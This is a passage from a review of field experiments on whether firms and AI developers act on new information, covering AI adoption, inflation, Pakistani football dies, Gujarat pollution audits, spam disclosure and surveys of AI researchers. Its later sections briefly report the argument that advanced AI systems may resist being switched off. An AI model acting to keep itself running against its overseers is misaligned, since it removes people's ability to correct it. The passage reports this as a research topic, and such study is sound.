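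If the difference is real, it might be partly because the figure that firms saw was for AI and robots combined. A metalworking company that read it would naturally have thought of robots, which 46% of firms in its sector already used. Cullen and colleagues suggest instead that robots are an established technology, so competitors' use of them is a clearer sign that they are worth having. Many firms were still only experimenting with AI.

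Another problem with the Italian study is that about 95% of the firms answered online or on a downloaded form, and could go back and change their first estimate after reading the correct figure. Some evidently did, because the informed firms' "initial" estimates were more accurate than the control group's. The 5% that answered in front of an interviewer showed no sign of this. The problem affects some of the study's results more than others.

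The contamination does not affect the 6.7-point increase, which only compares the two groups' plans, but it does affect every result that depends on how wrong a firm's initial estimate was. The researchers therefore used the control group to work out how initial estimates vary with a firm's characteristics, then predicted an initial estimate for every firm in both groups. Using these predictions, they estimate that firms gave the new figure a weight of 0.26, and that expecting one more percentage point of competitors to adopt robots raised a firm's own probability of planning to use them by 0.704 points.

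They also found that the information raised robot plans by 11.2 points among firms with the largest predicted errors and by 3.4 points among the rest. This is weak evidence that correcting mistaken beliefs caused the change, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.159). The comparison was also partly between different types of business, since a predicted error depends only on what kind of firm it is and which figure it saw. If the largest predicted errors were common in manufacturing, the bigger effect might only mean that factories have more use for robots.

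Firms' plans for robots look optimistic too. In the control group, 23.1% of firms used robots in 2025 and 37.6% intended to by 2027, although robot use in Italy had been growing slowly. The researchers planned, in the trial's registration, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, to ask some of the firms about their own adoption again a year later. Until those answers are published, the result covers only what firms intend to do.

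In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, including several economists from the Italian study, then ran a similar experiment in twelve euro area countries. They questioned senior executives at 3,316 firms in late 2025, mostly by telephone. They told half of the firms what share of similar firms in their own country had invested in AI, and what share had done so in Germany, France and Italy. The two groups' initial estimates were almost identical, so there is no sign of contamination here.

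The firms had underestimated domestic competitors by 14 points on average and foreign ones by 7. The information raised their predictions of future investment by 4.3 points for domestic competitors and 3.3 for foreign ones. Informed firms planned to spend 10.13% of their total investment on AI over the next year, a share more than a fifth higher than the control group's 8.33%.

Baumann and colleagues used two-stage least squares to separate the effects of firms' beliefs about domestic and foreign competitors. For each extra percentage point of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest in AI, its own planned AI share rose by 0.570 points. The estimate for foreign competitors was −0.224 and not statistically significant. This null result is more informative than the Italian one because its p-value of 0.157 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.53 to +0.09, which excludes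 all positive effects except very small ones.

Every informed firm received both figures, though, so the separation relies on some firms having misjudged their own country more badly than the others. Firms underestimated most in countries where AI investment was highest, such as Austria. If firms in those countries would respond more strongly to any news about AI, the estimate would wrongly count this as an effect of their beliefs about domestic competitors. The estimate of 0.570 may also be a little high. If foreign competitors have no effect, the average results imply an increase of about 0.42 points in planned AI spending for each point of belief (1.8 divided by 4.3).

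The foreign result does help rule out a simpler explanation. Hearing a surprisingly large percentage might lead people to give larger percentages in later answers, or make them feel they ought to invest more. Either reaction should have occurred with the foreign figures as well as the domestic ones.

The European firms' AI plans changed and the Italian firms' did not, but these results are compatible. The Italian survey measured whether a firm would use AI at all, while the European one measured how much it would spend. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether firms planned to spend anything on AI, they found no significant effect either. Over three quarters of the control group already planned to spend something, so the information could change the amount more easily than the decision to start.

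It is still unclear whether firms copied their competitors because they feared falling behind or because they had learned that the technology was useful. Fear should matter more where competition is strong. The estimated effect was larger in markets with many competitors in the European study, but larger in markets dominated by a few firms in the Italian study. Both studies' estimates were imprecise.

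Menkhoff found that information about competitors can also change decisions other than adoption. After learning how common AI was in their industry, German firms that already used it cut their prices. They may have realised that their advantage was smaller than they had thought. Firms that had not adopted AI became more optimistic about their business, perhaps because they now expected the same benefits. The price cuts were a direct response to news about competitors and need not have involved any change in what firms believed AI could do, so a researcher who measured only that belief could have misunderstood why the firms acted.

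### Inflation, employment and borrowing

*Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2020) used a survey of Italian firms that repeatedly gave the latest inflation figure to a randomly chosen group. Firms that expected higher inflation because of this information raised their prices and reduced their employment and capital.

The repetition probably matters. The tax advisors saw their figures only once, and a belief changed by a single figure can fade within weeks, as in the recession experiment. Firms that receive a new inflation figure in survey after survey have less time to forget it, and their beliefs can stay different from the control group's for long enough to affect slow decisions such as hiring.

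Expecting higher inflation had different effects when the central bank's interest rate was about as low as it could go. Firms with that expectation then raised their prices even more but no longer reduced employment. Coibion and colleagues attribute this to stronger effects on demand. When interest rates stay that low, higher expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, so firms may expect customers to spend more. In ordinary times, firms may associate inflation with rising costs.

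When firms respond so differently, the average effect across them might be small or zero, as may have happened with the tax advisors' hiring.

The experiment shows that giving firms the inflation figure reduced employment, but it is weaker evidence that beliefs about inflation alone did so. News about inflation can also change what people expect of economic growth, as Haaland and colleagues note, and a firm that expects a downturn has reason to cut jobs.

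Ropele, Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2022), in *Inflation Expectations and Corporate Borrowing Decisions*, studied how the same kind of information affected firms' borrowing. Firms with higher inflation expectations did not want to borrow more or less overall, but they moved from long-term loans to short-term ones with higher interest rates, and so paid more interest on average. Some also took out new long-term loans to pay off old ones, which fixed their interest rate before the increases they expected. Firms that knew more about financial products were especially likely to do this.

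The firms had several ways to respond to the information, and some chose one that cost little and could save money if interest rates rose. A researcher who had looked only at total borrowing would have concluded that the firms ignored the information, although the earlier paper did report greater demand for credit, so the effect on total borrowing is uncertain. Similarly, the tax advisors' unchanged hiring plans do not show that they ignored what they had learned. They may have responded through training or new software, although the evidence for those changes is also weak.

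### Conditions that go with action

Four conditions seem to make firms more likely to act on new information: the informed person has authority, the information is relevant to profit, it concerns competitors, and the firm has time to adjust. This is an untested comparison across studies that also differ in country, year, sample and the questions they asked. Menkhoff did randomly vary whether firms read about competitors or productivity, but no researcher in this group randomly varied authority or the time firms had to adjust.

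| Study | Who answered | What they learned | What changed | Plan or act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brüll and colleagues | German tax advisors, mostly owners | Share of tasks a computer could do | No detectable change in hiring; AI adoption plans may have risen | Plans and job advertisements |
| Merritt and colleagues | US and UK managers | Evidence that AI displaces workers | Less AI, fewer staff | Plans |
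| Menkhoff | German firms | AI's productivity gains, or its use in their industry | More AI adoption where the respondent had high authority | Act, a year later |
| Cullen and colleagues | Italian firms, often senior managers | Competitors' use of AI or robots | More robots; no detectable change in AI | Plans |
| Baumann and colleagues | Senior executives in 12 euro area countries | Competitors' investment in AI | Larger share of investment for AI | Plans |
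| Coibion and colleagues | Italian firms | Recent inflation | Higher prices, less employment and capital | Reported decisions |
| Ropele and colleagues | Italian firms | Recent inflation | Different types of loan | Act |

The evidence that authority matters is fairly direct, because Menkhoff observed its role within a single experiment. But authority cannot explain most of the differences in the table. The tax advisors mostly ran their own firms, and the executives in the European survey had similar power. The executives' investment plans changed while the tax advisors' hiring plans did not detectably change, so authority seems to let people act on a belief without giving them a reason to.

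A study that observes behaviour can miss a change if it ends too soon. A firm can change a price or refinance a loan fairly quickly, but hiring takes months and adopting a new technology may take longer. A year was enough for some German firms to adopt AI, whereas the data on the tax advisors' job advertisements covered only four months. Lack of time explains unchanged plans less well, since the advisors and the Italian firms were both looking ahead to 2027.

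The evidence on competitors is better than the evidence on time, because two experiments changed firms' beliefs about competitors and both found some effect on plans. In both, firms planned to do more after learning that their competitors were doing more than they had thought. Few firms had overestimated their competitors, but in the European study those few tended to reduce their planned AI spending when they learned the true figure. This suggests that the effect can work in both directions, so an announcement that competitors are holding back might make a firm hold back too, though these studies contain much less evidence about that.

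Most of the results in the table are consistent with the idea that firms act on new beliefs when those beliefs are relevant to profit. A firm that learns that AI raises productivity, or that its competitors are investing, has a commercial reason to invest. A firm that expects interest rates to rise can save money by fixing its borrowing rate now. The tax advisors' decision to keep hiring also fits, since they were short of clerks and had clients to serve.

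The managers in the United States and Britain fit this pattern less well. The displacement video gave their employers no obvious reason to use less AI, yet it had the largest effect on AI plans in any of these experiments. It was also the only information here that was mainly about harm to people. The workers who might lose their jobs included the managers' own staff, whom they knew and would have to face, and the managers gave up nothing by saying they would use less AI. A warning about a product's safety usually concerns strangers, and acting on it can be expensive. It would help to know how many of the managers kept to their plans once their employers asked them to use more AI.

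## Trials that changed incentives as well as information

If an experiment only supplies information and a firm does nothing, researchers can rarely tell whether the firm disbelieved the warning or had no reason to act on it. They can learn more by also changing what people gain or lose from acting or from telling the truth.

Three field experiments changed incentives as well as information. In Pakistan, more football factories adopted a cost-saving tool after researchers paid workers to show the owner that they could use it. In India, pollution auditors reported much more honestly once the plants they inspected no longer chose and paid them, and the dirtiest plants then polluted less. In the United States, organisations whose computers sent a lot of spam reduced it after researchers sent them reports and published the results. The spam experiment comes closest to telling a technology firm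 that it is harming others, but its evidence on why organisations responded is the weakest of the three.

### Football factories in Pakistan

The football factories that Merritt and colleagues mention are in Sialkot, which makes about 30 million balls a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a hydraulic press. Unlike hexagons, pentagons leave gaps when packed together, so even experienced cutters wasted 20% to 24% of each sheet they used for pentagons. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, describe a new die that packs pentagons more tightly, raising the yield from about 250 per sheet to at least 272.

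In May 2012 the researchers gave this die to 35 randomly chosen firms and trained a cutter at each one. No cutter needed more than three sheets to reach 272 pentagons. The median firm could have recovered its remaining switching costs, such as new printing screens, in 22 days. Yet after 15 months only five of the 35 firms had made more than 1,000 balls with the die.

The die did work. One of the city's largest firms, which had received nothing from the researchers, bought 32 dies in those 15 months and eight more later. But it paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus, while over 90% of firms in the city paid theirs only by the piece.

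A basic ball cost 211 rupees to make, about $2.11, and the new die saved the owner roughly 2.2 rupees of material per ball on average. A head cutter typically earned 1.5 rupees per ball however long it took, so a slower die reduced his hourly pay. Atkin and colleagues cautiously assumed that the new die would double the time needed to cut pentagons, which take up about a third of cutting time. In later tests, cutters needed only 27% longer per sheet, or about 17% longer per pentagon, since each sheet yielded more of them. The table shows what the assumed and measured slowdowns mean for the cutter and the owner.

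| Extra time per pentagon | Change in cutter's hourly pay | Raise per ball that would make up for it | Owner's saving per ball after the raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −25% | 0.50 rupees | 1.7 rupees |
| 17% | −5% | 0.09 rupees | 2.1 rupees |

Almost any owner could have compensated the cutter in full and kept most of the saving, but few changed how they paid their cutters. Asked why, owners most often said workers would expect more incentives in future. Others thought workers would find such payments unfair, or had never considered making them.

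Cutters therefore had a reason to discourage the owner from using the die. Of 18 owners who explained in spring 2013 why they weren't using it, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling. At one factory, the cutter privately told the researchers that the die produced 10 to 12 extra pentagons per sheet, then told the owner that it produced "only 2 to 4".

Owners listened to cutters even though the cutters had an obvious interest in the answer. A cutter's advice was usually useful, because he and the owner would both want a faster die and both reject a useless one. They disagreed only about a die that saved leather but slowed cutting. The city's experience with an earlier invention fits this explanation. In 1994, firms began using a die that cut two pentagons at once, which made cutters faster. All 14 owners who could remember said they had adopted it within six months,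 and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters.

In autumn 2013, Atkin and colleagues tested whether a payment to workers would help. Of the original firms, 31 still made footballs, and the researchers reminded all of them about the die and offered another demonstration. At each of 15 firms chosen at random from the 31, they also explained to the owner the conflict over pay. They then offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120 at each of these 15 firms, about a month's earnings each, for showing the owner that they could use the new pattern competently.

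Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 whose workers could earn the bonus had adopted it, compared with none of the other 13. After allowing for differences between types of firm, the researchers estimated that the offer raised adoption by 32 percentage points across all firms that received it, including those that declined. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, even with so few firms, but its size is very uncertain. After about a year, one firm without the bonus had also adopted the die, and the estimate had fallen to 27 points, significant only at the 10% level.

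Atkin and colleagues argue that the payments were too small to have worked simply by making the switch cheaper, since the median firm would save $413 a month by using the die. They estimated how large any hidden costs of switching must have been to explain why so few firms adopted it at first, then calculated how many firms a subsidy of $320 ($270 for the workers and $50 for the owner's expenses) would have persuaded. If owners thought there was at least a 5% chance that the die worked, the subsidy would have raised adoption by at most 10 percentage points. The reminder alone cannot explain the result either, because every firm received it.

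But the firms offered the bonus also received an explanation of why their workers might object, along with 20 sheets of material for practice. Some owners may have adopted the die because they knew to discount their cutter's advice, or because the cutter had already got through the slow period of learning to use it. The experiment cannot separate these effects from that of the bonus.

Information alone seems to have failed mainly because it did not convince the owners. Atkin and colleagues concluded that many never believed the demonstration they had seen. In some factories, the owner may have believed it but been unable to act because no one was willing to cut with the new die. The bonus gave workers a reason to show the owner what the die could do. Owners already wanted higher profits, so they needed no new incentive.

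### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A factory owner who learns that the factory pollutes a river is in a different position, because most of the harm falls on other people. Governments often rely on outside auditors to find such problems, but the audited firm usually chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

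Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the regulator. A proper audit at a typical textile plant cost around $800, but plants in the control group paid about $480 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement.

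The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed $900 from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

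Engineers also repeated readings at some control plants near the end of the trial, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported under each system with the plants' actual pollution. The table shows the share of readings for soot and other airborne particles that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where an auditor might place an invented figure to make the plant look compliant without attracting attention.

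| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of particle readings were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors in that group falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some readings still clustered just below the limit, which suggests that some false reporting continued.

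Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. The change therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have produced this. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who started doing the work properly would spend about $520 more per audit, while the new system paid only about $420 more on average. An auditor could have made a larger profit by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings. With the accuracy bonus, an auditor earning $1,050 received $570 more than the usual price, enough to cover the extra spending. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, relative to the control group and to earlier trends. But everyone under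 the new system became eligible at the same time, so the researchers had no random comparison for the bonus. They couldn't test the other three changes separately either.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41), mainly because of a reduction in water pollution. The estimate depended partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the control group, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. They argue that those high readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

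The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the improvement came from plants far above the limit, which polluted less but still exceeded it. This fits how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

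The rule for when a firm should act explains the plants' response. An honest report made a penalty more likely, but for a plant slightly over the limit, the expected penalty was still too small to justify paying for cleaner production. For a plant at ten times the limit, the expected penalty could easily be large enough. In both cases, most of the harm to people downstream remained external to the plant.

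Under the old system, the regulator could penalize polluters but could not rely on the auditors' figures. Independent pay and repeat measurements gave auditors a reason to report the truth, but that would have done little to reduce pollution in the river without the regulator's penalties. Better reports might also have alerted some managers to pollution they hadn't known about. But the improvement was concentrated where penalties were likely, and there is no obvious reason for that pattern if the main cause was managers learning about their pollution.

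Plants could still avoid a bad report by not filing one. Each year, about 30% of the plants under the new system filed no report, much as in the control group, although the law required most of them to file. Among the plants that filed, the estimated fall in emissions was smaller and not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues think especially dirty plants in the control group were less likely to file. An evaluation system for AI companies would have a similar weakness if a lab could refuse an evaluation of its most worrying model.

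Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly through less pollution. They stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions. The trial also lasted only two years, and auditors might have started colluding with the engineers who checked them if it had run longer.

### Warning organisations about spam

Spam is another external harm. Criminals may take control of an organisation's computers and use them to send large amounts of it, often without the organisation noticing. Recipients bear much of the harm, while the organisation would have to pay to find and clean the infected machines. It still has some reason to do so, because an intruder who can send spam may also steal data, and other companies may start blocking its email.

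He, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume*, ran a randomised experiment on 7,919 organisations in the United States. They prepared reports that compared each organisation's outgoing spam with that of others in its industry, then shared the reports either privately or publicly. They found that a report combined with publicity significantly reduced spam from organisations that had originally sent a lot of it.

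That result is a good reason to take public disclosure seriously, but it does not show that publicity worked better than a private warning, because the significant effect in the public group may come from the report itself as well as from the publicity. As with the Italian firms' plans for robots and AI, the claim needs a direct test of the difference, in this case between organisations that received public reports and those that received private ones.

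Focusing on large spammers is reasonable, since an organisation that sends almost no spam has little to reduce. But a result for one subgroup may be due to chance, so an independent replication would be valuable. He and colleagues also found that organisations were influenced by others in their industry. If organisations without a public report improved because their rivals did, a simple comparison would understate the effect of publicity.

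Publicity may work for at least two reasons. It can give a firm more reason to deal with spam, because customers may leave or executives may feel embarrassed. It can also bring the problem to someone with more authority. A private email may reach a technician with no budget, while a public ranking may reach the chief executive through a customer or a journalist. If this second reason explains the effect, a private warning sent directly to the chief executive might work just as well. An experiment could test this by randomly varying both who receives the warning and whether it is public.

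*Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* describes a later trial in Asia that combined warnings and publicity from the start. Researchers randomly divided 1,262 organisations in places including Hong Kong, mainland China and Singapore into two equal groups. They sent one group advisory emails in July, September and November 2017, and a public website showed how those organisations ranked. These organisations went on to send significantly less spam than the control group, and there was weaker evidence that some also hosted fewer phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Because the same organisations received both the emails and the publicity, the trial can show that the combination reduced spam but not how much each part contributed.

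Both trials mainly measured the amount of spam, from which we can't tell what share of organisations fixed the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten organisations together send 10,000 spam messages a day and one of them sends 9,000. If that one fixes its computers and the others do nothing, spam falls by 90% but only 10% of organisations have acted. If the nine small senders clean up instead, most of the spam continues. The total matters more to the people receiving spam, but predicting whether a particular company will respond to a warning requires knowing how many companies acted.

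These trials also show less clearly than the football and pollution experiments why organisations had failed to act. Some may not have known that their computers were infected, and a private report could have been enough for them. Others may have known but decided that the problem was not worth fixing, and publicity would have given them a reason to change their minds. Any that did not know, and would not have thought the problem worth fixing if they had, would have needed both the report and the publicity.

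Andrew Whinston, one of the researchers on the American trial, favours making the results public. In McCombs School of Business' *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, he proposes that the US government fund an independent body to monitor companies' security and name the worst offenders, arguing that customers dislike dealing with insecure firms. This approach depends on customers having alternatives and caring enough to switch. It also works best when the information is safe to publish, as with a spam ranking, which does not tell criminals how to break into a company's computers. A detailed account of how to get dangerous help from an AI model could itself cause harm.

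### Small firms, measurable harms and known fixes

All three problems were easier to deal with than many risks from AI. The typical football factory had about 25 employees, and the plants in Gujarat each had less than about $2 million in capital. An owner with the right information could often make the decision alone. At a large company, a warning may pass through several managers, each with some reason to soften it, so a bonus for the person who first finds the problem might not be enough.

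Other people could also check what was reported. A cutter could count the pentagons from a sheet in front of the owner within three minutes. Engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor. Outsiders can see spam because it arrives on their computers. The auditors' bonus worked only because their readings could be compared with a second one. If two competent teams tested an AI model and disagreed about whether it was dangerous, a bonus for matching the second team would reward agreement more than accuracy.

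The people involved in these trials mostly knew how to fix the problem or could find out. The new die already existed, textile plants could install equipment to treat their waste, and a technician could remove malicious software from a computer. Some AI safety problems are similar, such as a known flaw in a filter that blocks dangerous requests. For others, a lab may have no reliable fix and may have to delay or withhold the model, which costs far more than a month's pay for two workers. A company with more to lose has more reason to dispute a warning and pressure whoever gives it.

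Rewarding accuracy is especially hard when researchers estimate the risk of rare disasters. If one researcher puts the chance of a serious accident at 2% and another puts it at 0.1%, there will probably be no accident in either case. Finding out who was closer could take many years or a large number of similar systems.

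## AI researchers and product developers told about risk

Nobody appears to have published a randomised information experiment on frontier lab staff. A few researchers have run experiments on other people who build or study AI, such as programming students, freelance engineers and academics. Most of these experiments were small or asked about hypothetical choices, and none told developers that a model they were about to release might be dangerous. The rest of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys in which people describe their own beliefs and actions.

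AI researchers often say that hearing about risk affected their views, but there is much less evidence that warnings change what anyone builds. Product developers do act on some risks, mainly those that could drive away users or clients. Even then, they often have no fix that keeps the product as useful.

### Engineers warned about biased data

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial that comes closest to an information experiment on AI developers' work. About 400 engineers each wrote a program to predict people's maths test scores from job application details. Roughly 80% of the engineers were taking a machine learning course at a large research university, and the rest were freelancers. The program was a graded assignment for the students, and the researchers also randomly varied how strongly they rewarded good performance. The engineers then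 used their programs to predict the scores of 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

Each engineer received one of four packages at random:

- data on a sample of people that did not represent the population
- data on a representative sample
- the unrepresentative data, with a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the unrepresentative data, the same reminder and a short, plain guide to correcting for this kind of sample

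The risk was that a program would systematically misjudge certain job applicants, which would harm them and not the engineer. The engineers had full control over their own programs, and the researchers judged them on the programs they wrote, not on what they said they would do.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by reducing random errors. It did little to stop programs from consistently predicting too high or too low for the same kinds of people, which was the problem it described. Perhaps the engineers took more care but didn't know how to reduce bias.

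The guide told engineers what to do, and those who understood it reduced bias. But most engineers didn't follow it, and programs from the group that received it were worse overall than programs from the group that received only the reminder. Engineers who ignored the guide may have found it too hard to apply, run out of time or decided it wasn't worth the effort. The success of those who understood it is weaker evidence than the other results, because the experiment didn't randomise who understood it, and better programmers would probably have written better programs anyway.

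Representative data reduced bias more reliably than advice did. About a third of the benefit arose because engineers with representative data worked longer and responded more to rewards. As in the Pakistani football factories, changing the conditions of the work achieved more than telling people about the problem.

### An hour's conversation about advanced AI

In February and March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its dangers. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through informal recommendations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

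Gates asked the researchers to respond to two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were divided on both. Some expected ordinary testing to catch any problems before release, and many thought companies or governments were already dealing with the issue.

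Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of these, 51% (about 42 people) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about 12 people) said it had caused them to take some new action at work.

More than three times as many people reported new beliefs as reported new actions. This does not necessarily show a gap between belief and action, because the beliefs question was yes-or-no and did not record how much someone's beliefs had changed or in which direction. A researcher who left the interview more convinced that the dangers were exaggerated could truthfully have answered yes, and would have had no reason to work differently.

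Many of those who became more worried may not have had such a reason either. Of the interviewees who expected AI to reach roughly human level, 40% thought this would take between 50 and 200 years, and 18% thought it would take longer. A computer vision researcher who comes to believe in a danger a century away need not change projects within six months. Others said they had different skills and priorities, or would need a specific research question close to their own work. Academics also commit to projects for years, so some may have acted after Gates stopped asking.

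The 15% could also be too high. Gates had no control group, and researchers regularly read new papers and start new projects, so the interviewees had to judge for themselves whether the interview was the cause. They were also replying to their interviewer, who hoped to interest more researchers in AI safety, and may have given the answers they thought the interviewer wanted.

Almost everyone replied to the follow-up email, so dropouts can't have distorted the results much. The low response to the original invitations is a bigger problem, because people willing to spend an hour discussing the dangers of AI were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation.

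Gates also asked 55 of the researchers whether they would be interested in working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Thirteen said they might be. None of them later reported a new action, but this is weak evidence that intentions don't predict behaviour, because with numbers this small it could easily be a coincidence. If 11 of the 82 people who replied had expressed interest and 12 had taken action, the chance of no overlap would be about one in six if the two were unrelated. A new action at work could also be a much smaller step than taking up alignment research, so people could take one without being interested in the other.

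Gates asked 58 people at the time whether the conversation had changed their mind about anything. The 24 who said it had were more likely to report a lasting effect months later. Agreeing with the two arguments during the interview did not predict a lasting effect, possibly because many of those who agreed had already agreed before it.

### What later surveys add

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, and 47% of the experts said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. In 2022, only 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment, so the idea seems to have spread, though the samples and questions differ.

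More technical ideas were less familiar. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. This is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field writes in the abstract that 21% had heard of the term, but in the detailed results that figure covers only those who knew it at least fairly well.

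Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, in which case teaching researchers about it should make them more concerned. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

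The survey included a small randomised experiment that could have helped to settle this. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random:

- an account of alignment fears by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook
- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as the control

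Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant. Field takes this as evidence that experts' worldviews are hard to shift.

The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, compared with the 700 per group that Haaland and colleagues recommend. A simple comparison of two groups of 22 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. Asking the questions twice makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the experiment could still easily miss a moderate effect. Field also did not measure any decisions, so even a clear change in beliefs could not have revealed a belief–action gap.

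In another experiment, AI researchers were much less likely to support a project after reading that it had no safeguards. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked them whether they would support a hypothetical AI project if they believed that the system had experiences. Support was 54% among researchers who read nothing about safeguards, 22% among those who read that the project had none, and 56% among those who read that it had some. Reading that there were no safeguards lowered average support by nearly a full standard deviation. Reading that there were safeguards hardly raised it, perhaps because most people had already assumed that a serious project would have some.

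That effect is far larger than demand effects usually are. But the researchers were learning a new fact about an imaginary project, whereas Field's passages were meant to change readers' minds about the real world. Opposing an imaginary project also has no consequences for the researchers.

We can learn little about frontier labs from general surveys, because few respondents work there. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts ranked AI risks, but only nine of them worked at a frontier AI company. A public statement from July 2026 is better evidence of concern inside the labs. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

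Signing such a statement is an action, and a bigger commitment than ticking a box in an anonymous survey. But nobody knows what information led people to sign, or whether they have since made different decisions about their own models. Many may have thought that slowing down would work only if every lab did it, in which case asking the government for help was a reasonable way to act on their beliefs.

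### Developers choosing between two models

Most people who build AI products use models that someone else trained. They may learn about a model's dangers from its model card, a document published with it that describes its uses and limitations. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 of these cards on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those used wording copied from other cards.

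Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG, a tool that drafts a fuller risk report. It finds risks in the model cards of similar models and in a database of past AI incidents. A language model then adapts these risks to the model in question, ranks them and suggests ways to reduce them. In the final test, 38 AI developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals used RiskRAG's reports to choose between models for a media company.

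Each participant completed two tasks, choosing a model to write descriptions of photographs for web pages in one and a model to produce subtitles for broadcasts in the other. For each task, they read about two models and picked one. They then read about an incident in which an AI system had gone wrong in the same kind of work, and saw a risk report on the models. In the photograph task, the system had labelled a Black couple as gorillas. Participants could then keep or change their choice. Everyone saw RiskRAG's reports in one task and the risk sections of ordinary model cards in the other, in random order.

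Of the 38 developers, 31 (82%) changed their choice after reading RiskRAG's reports and 29 (76%) did so after reading the ordinary cards. Even if two developers switched only with RiskRAG's reports and none switched only with the ordinary cards, the case most favourable to RiskRAG, a standard test would give a p-value of 0.5. The experiment therefore provides no real evidence that the richer reports changed more decisions.

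More strikingly, about three quarters of the developers changed their minds, whichever report they read. The warnings may have had a large effect in both tasks, but the experiment cannot show this because nobody made a second choice without first reading a warning. Rao and colleagues deliberately picked models of similar quality, so developers had little reason to prefer one. If they had tossed a coin for their second choice, half would have switched. Some may also have taken the invitation to reconsider, straight after a story about a disaster, as a hint that they had chosen badly.

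The richer report did improve how developers explained their choices. They mentioned more risks and more ways to reduce them, and three of the paper's authors, who scored the explanations, rated their reasoning higher. Some of this was probably copying, since the report listed both risks and ways to reduce them. Developers became less confident after reading either kind of report. Their confidence fell further with RiskRAG, but the difference was not statistically significant.

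Choosing a model in a study is very different from deciding whether to release one. The developers had to pick one of two similar models, and they lost nothing by switching. They could not reject both, ask for more testing or delay the product, which are the options that matter most in a safety decision. They also had no launch date to meet and no manager to persuade. An experiment in which developers lost part of a payment if they rejected both models would better show how they weigh a risk against a cost.

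### Reading a code of ethics

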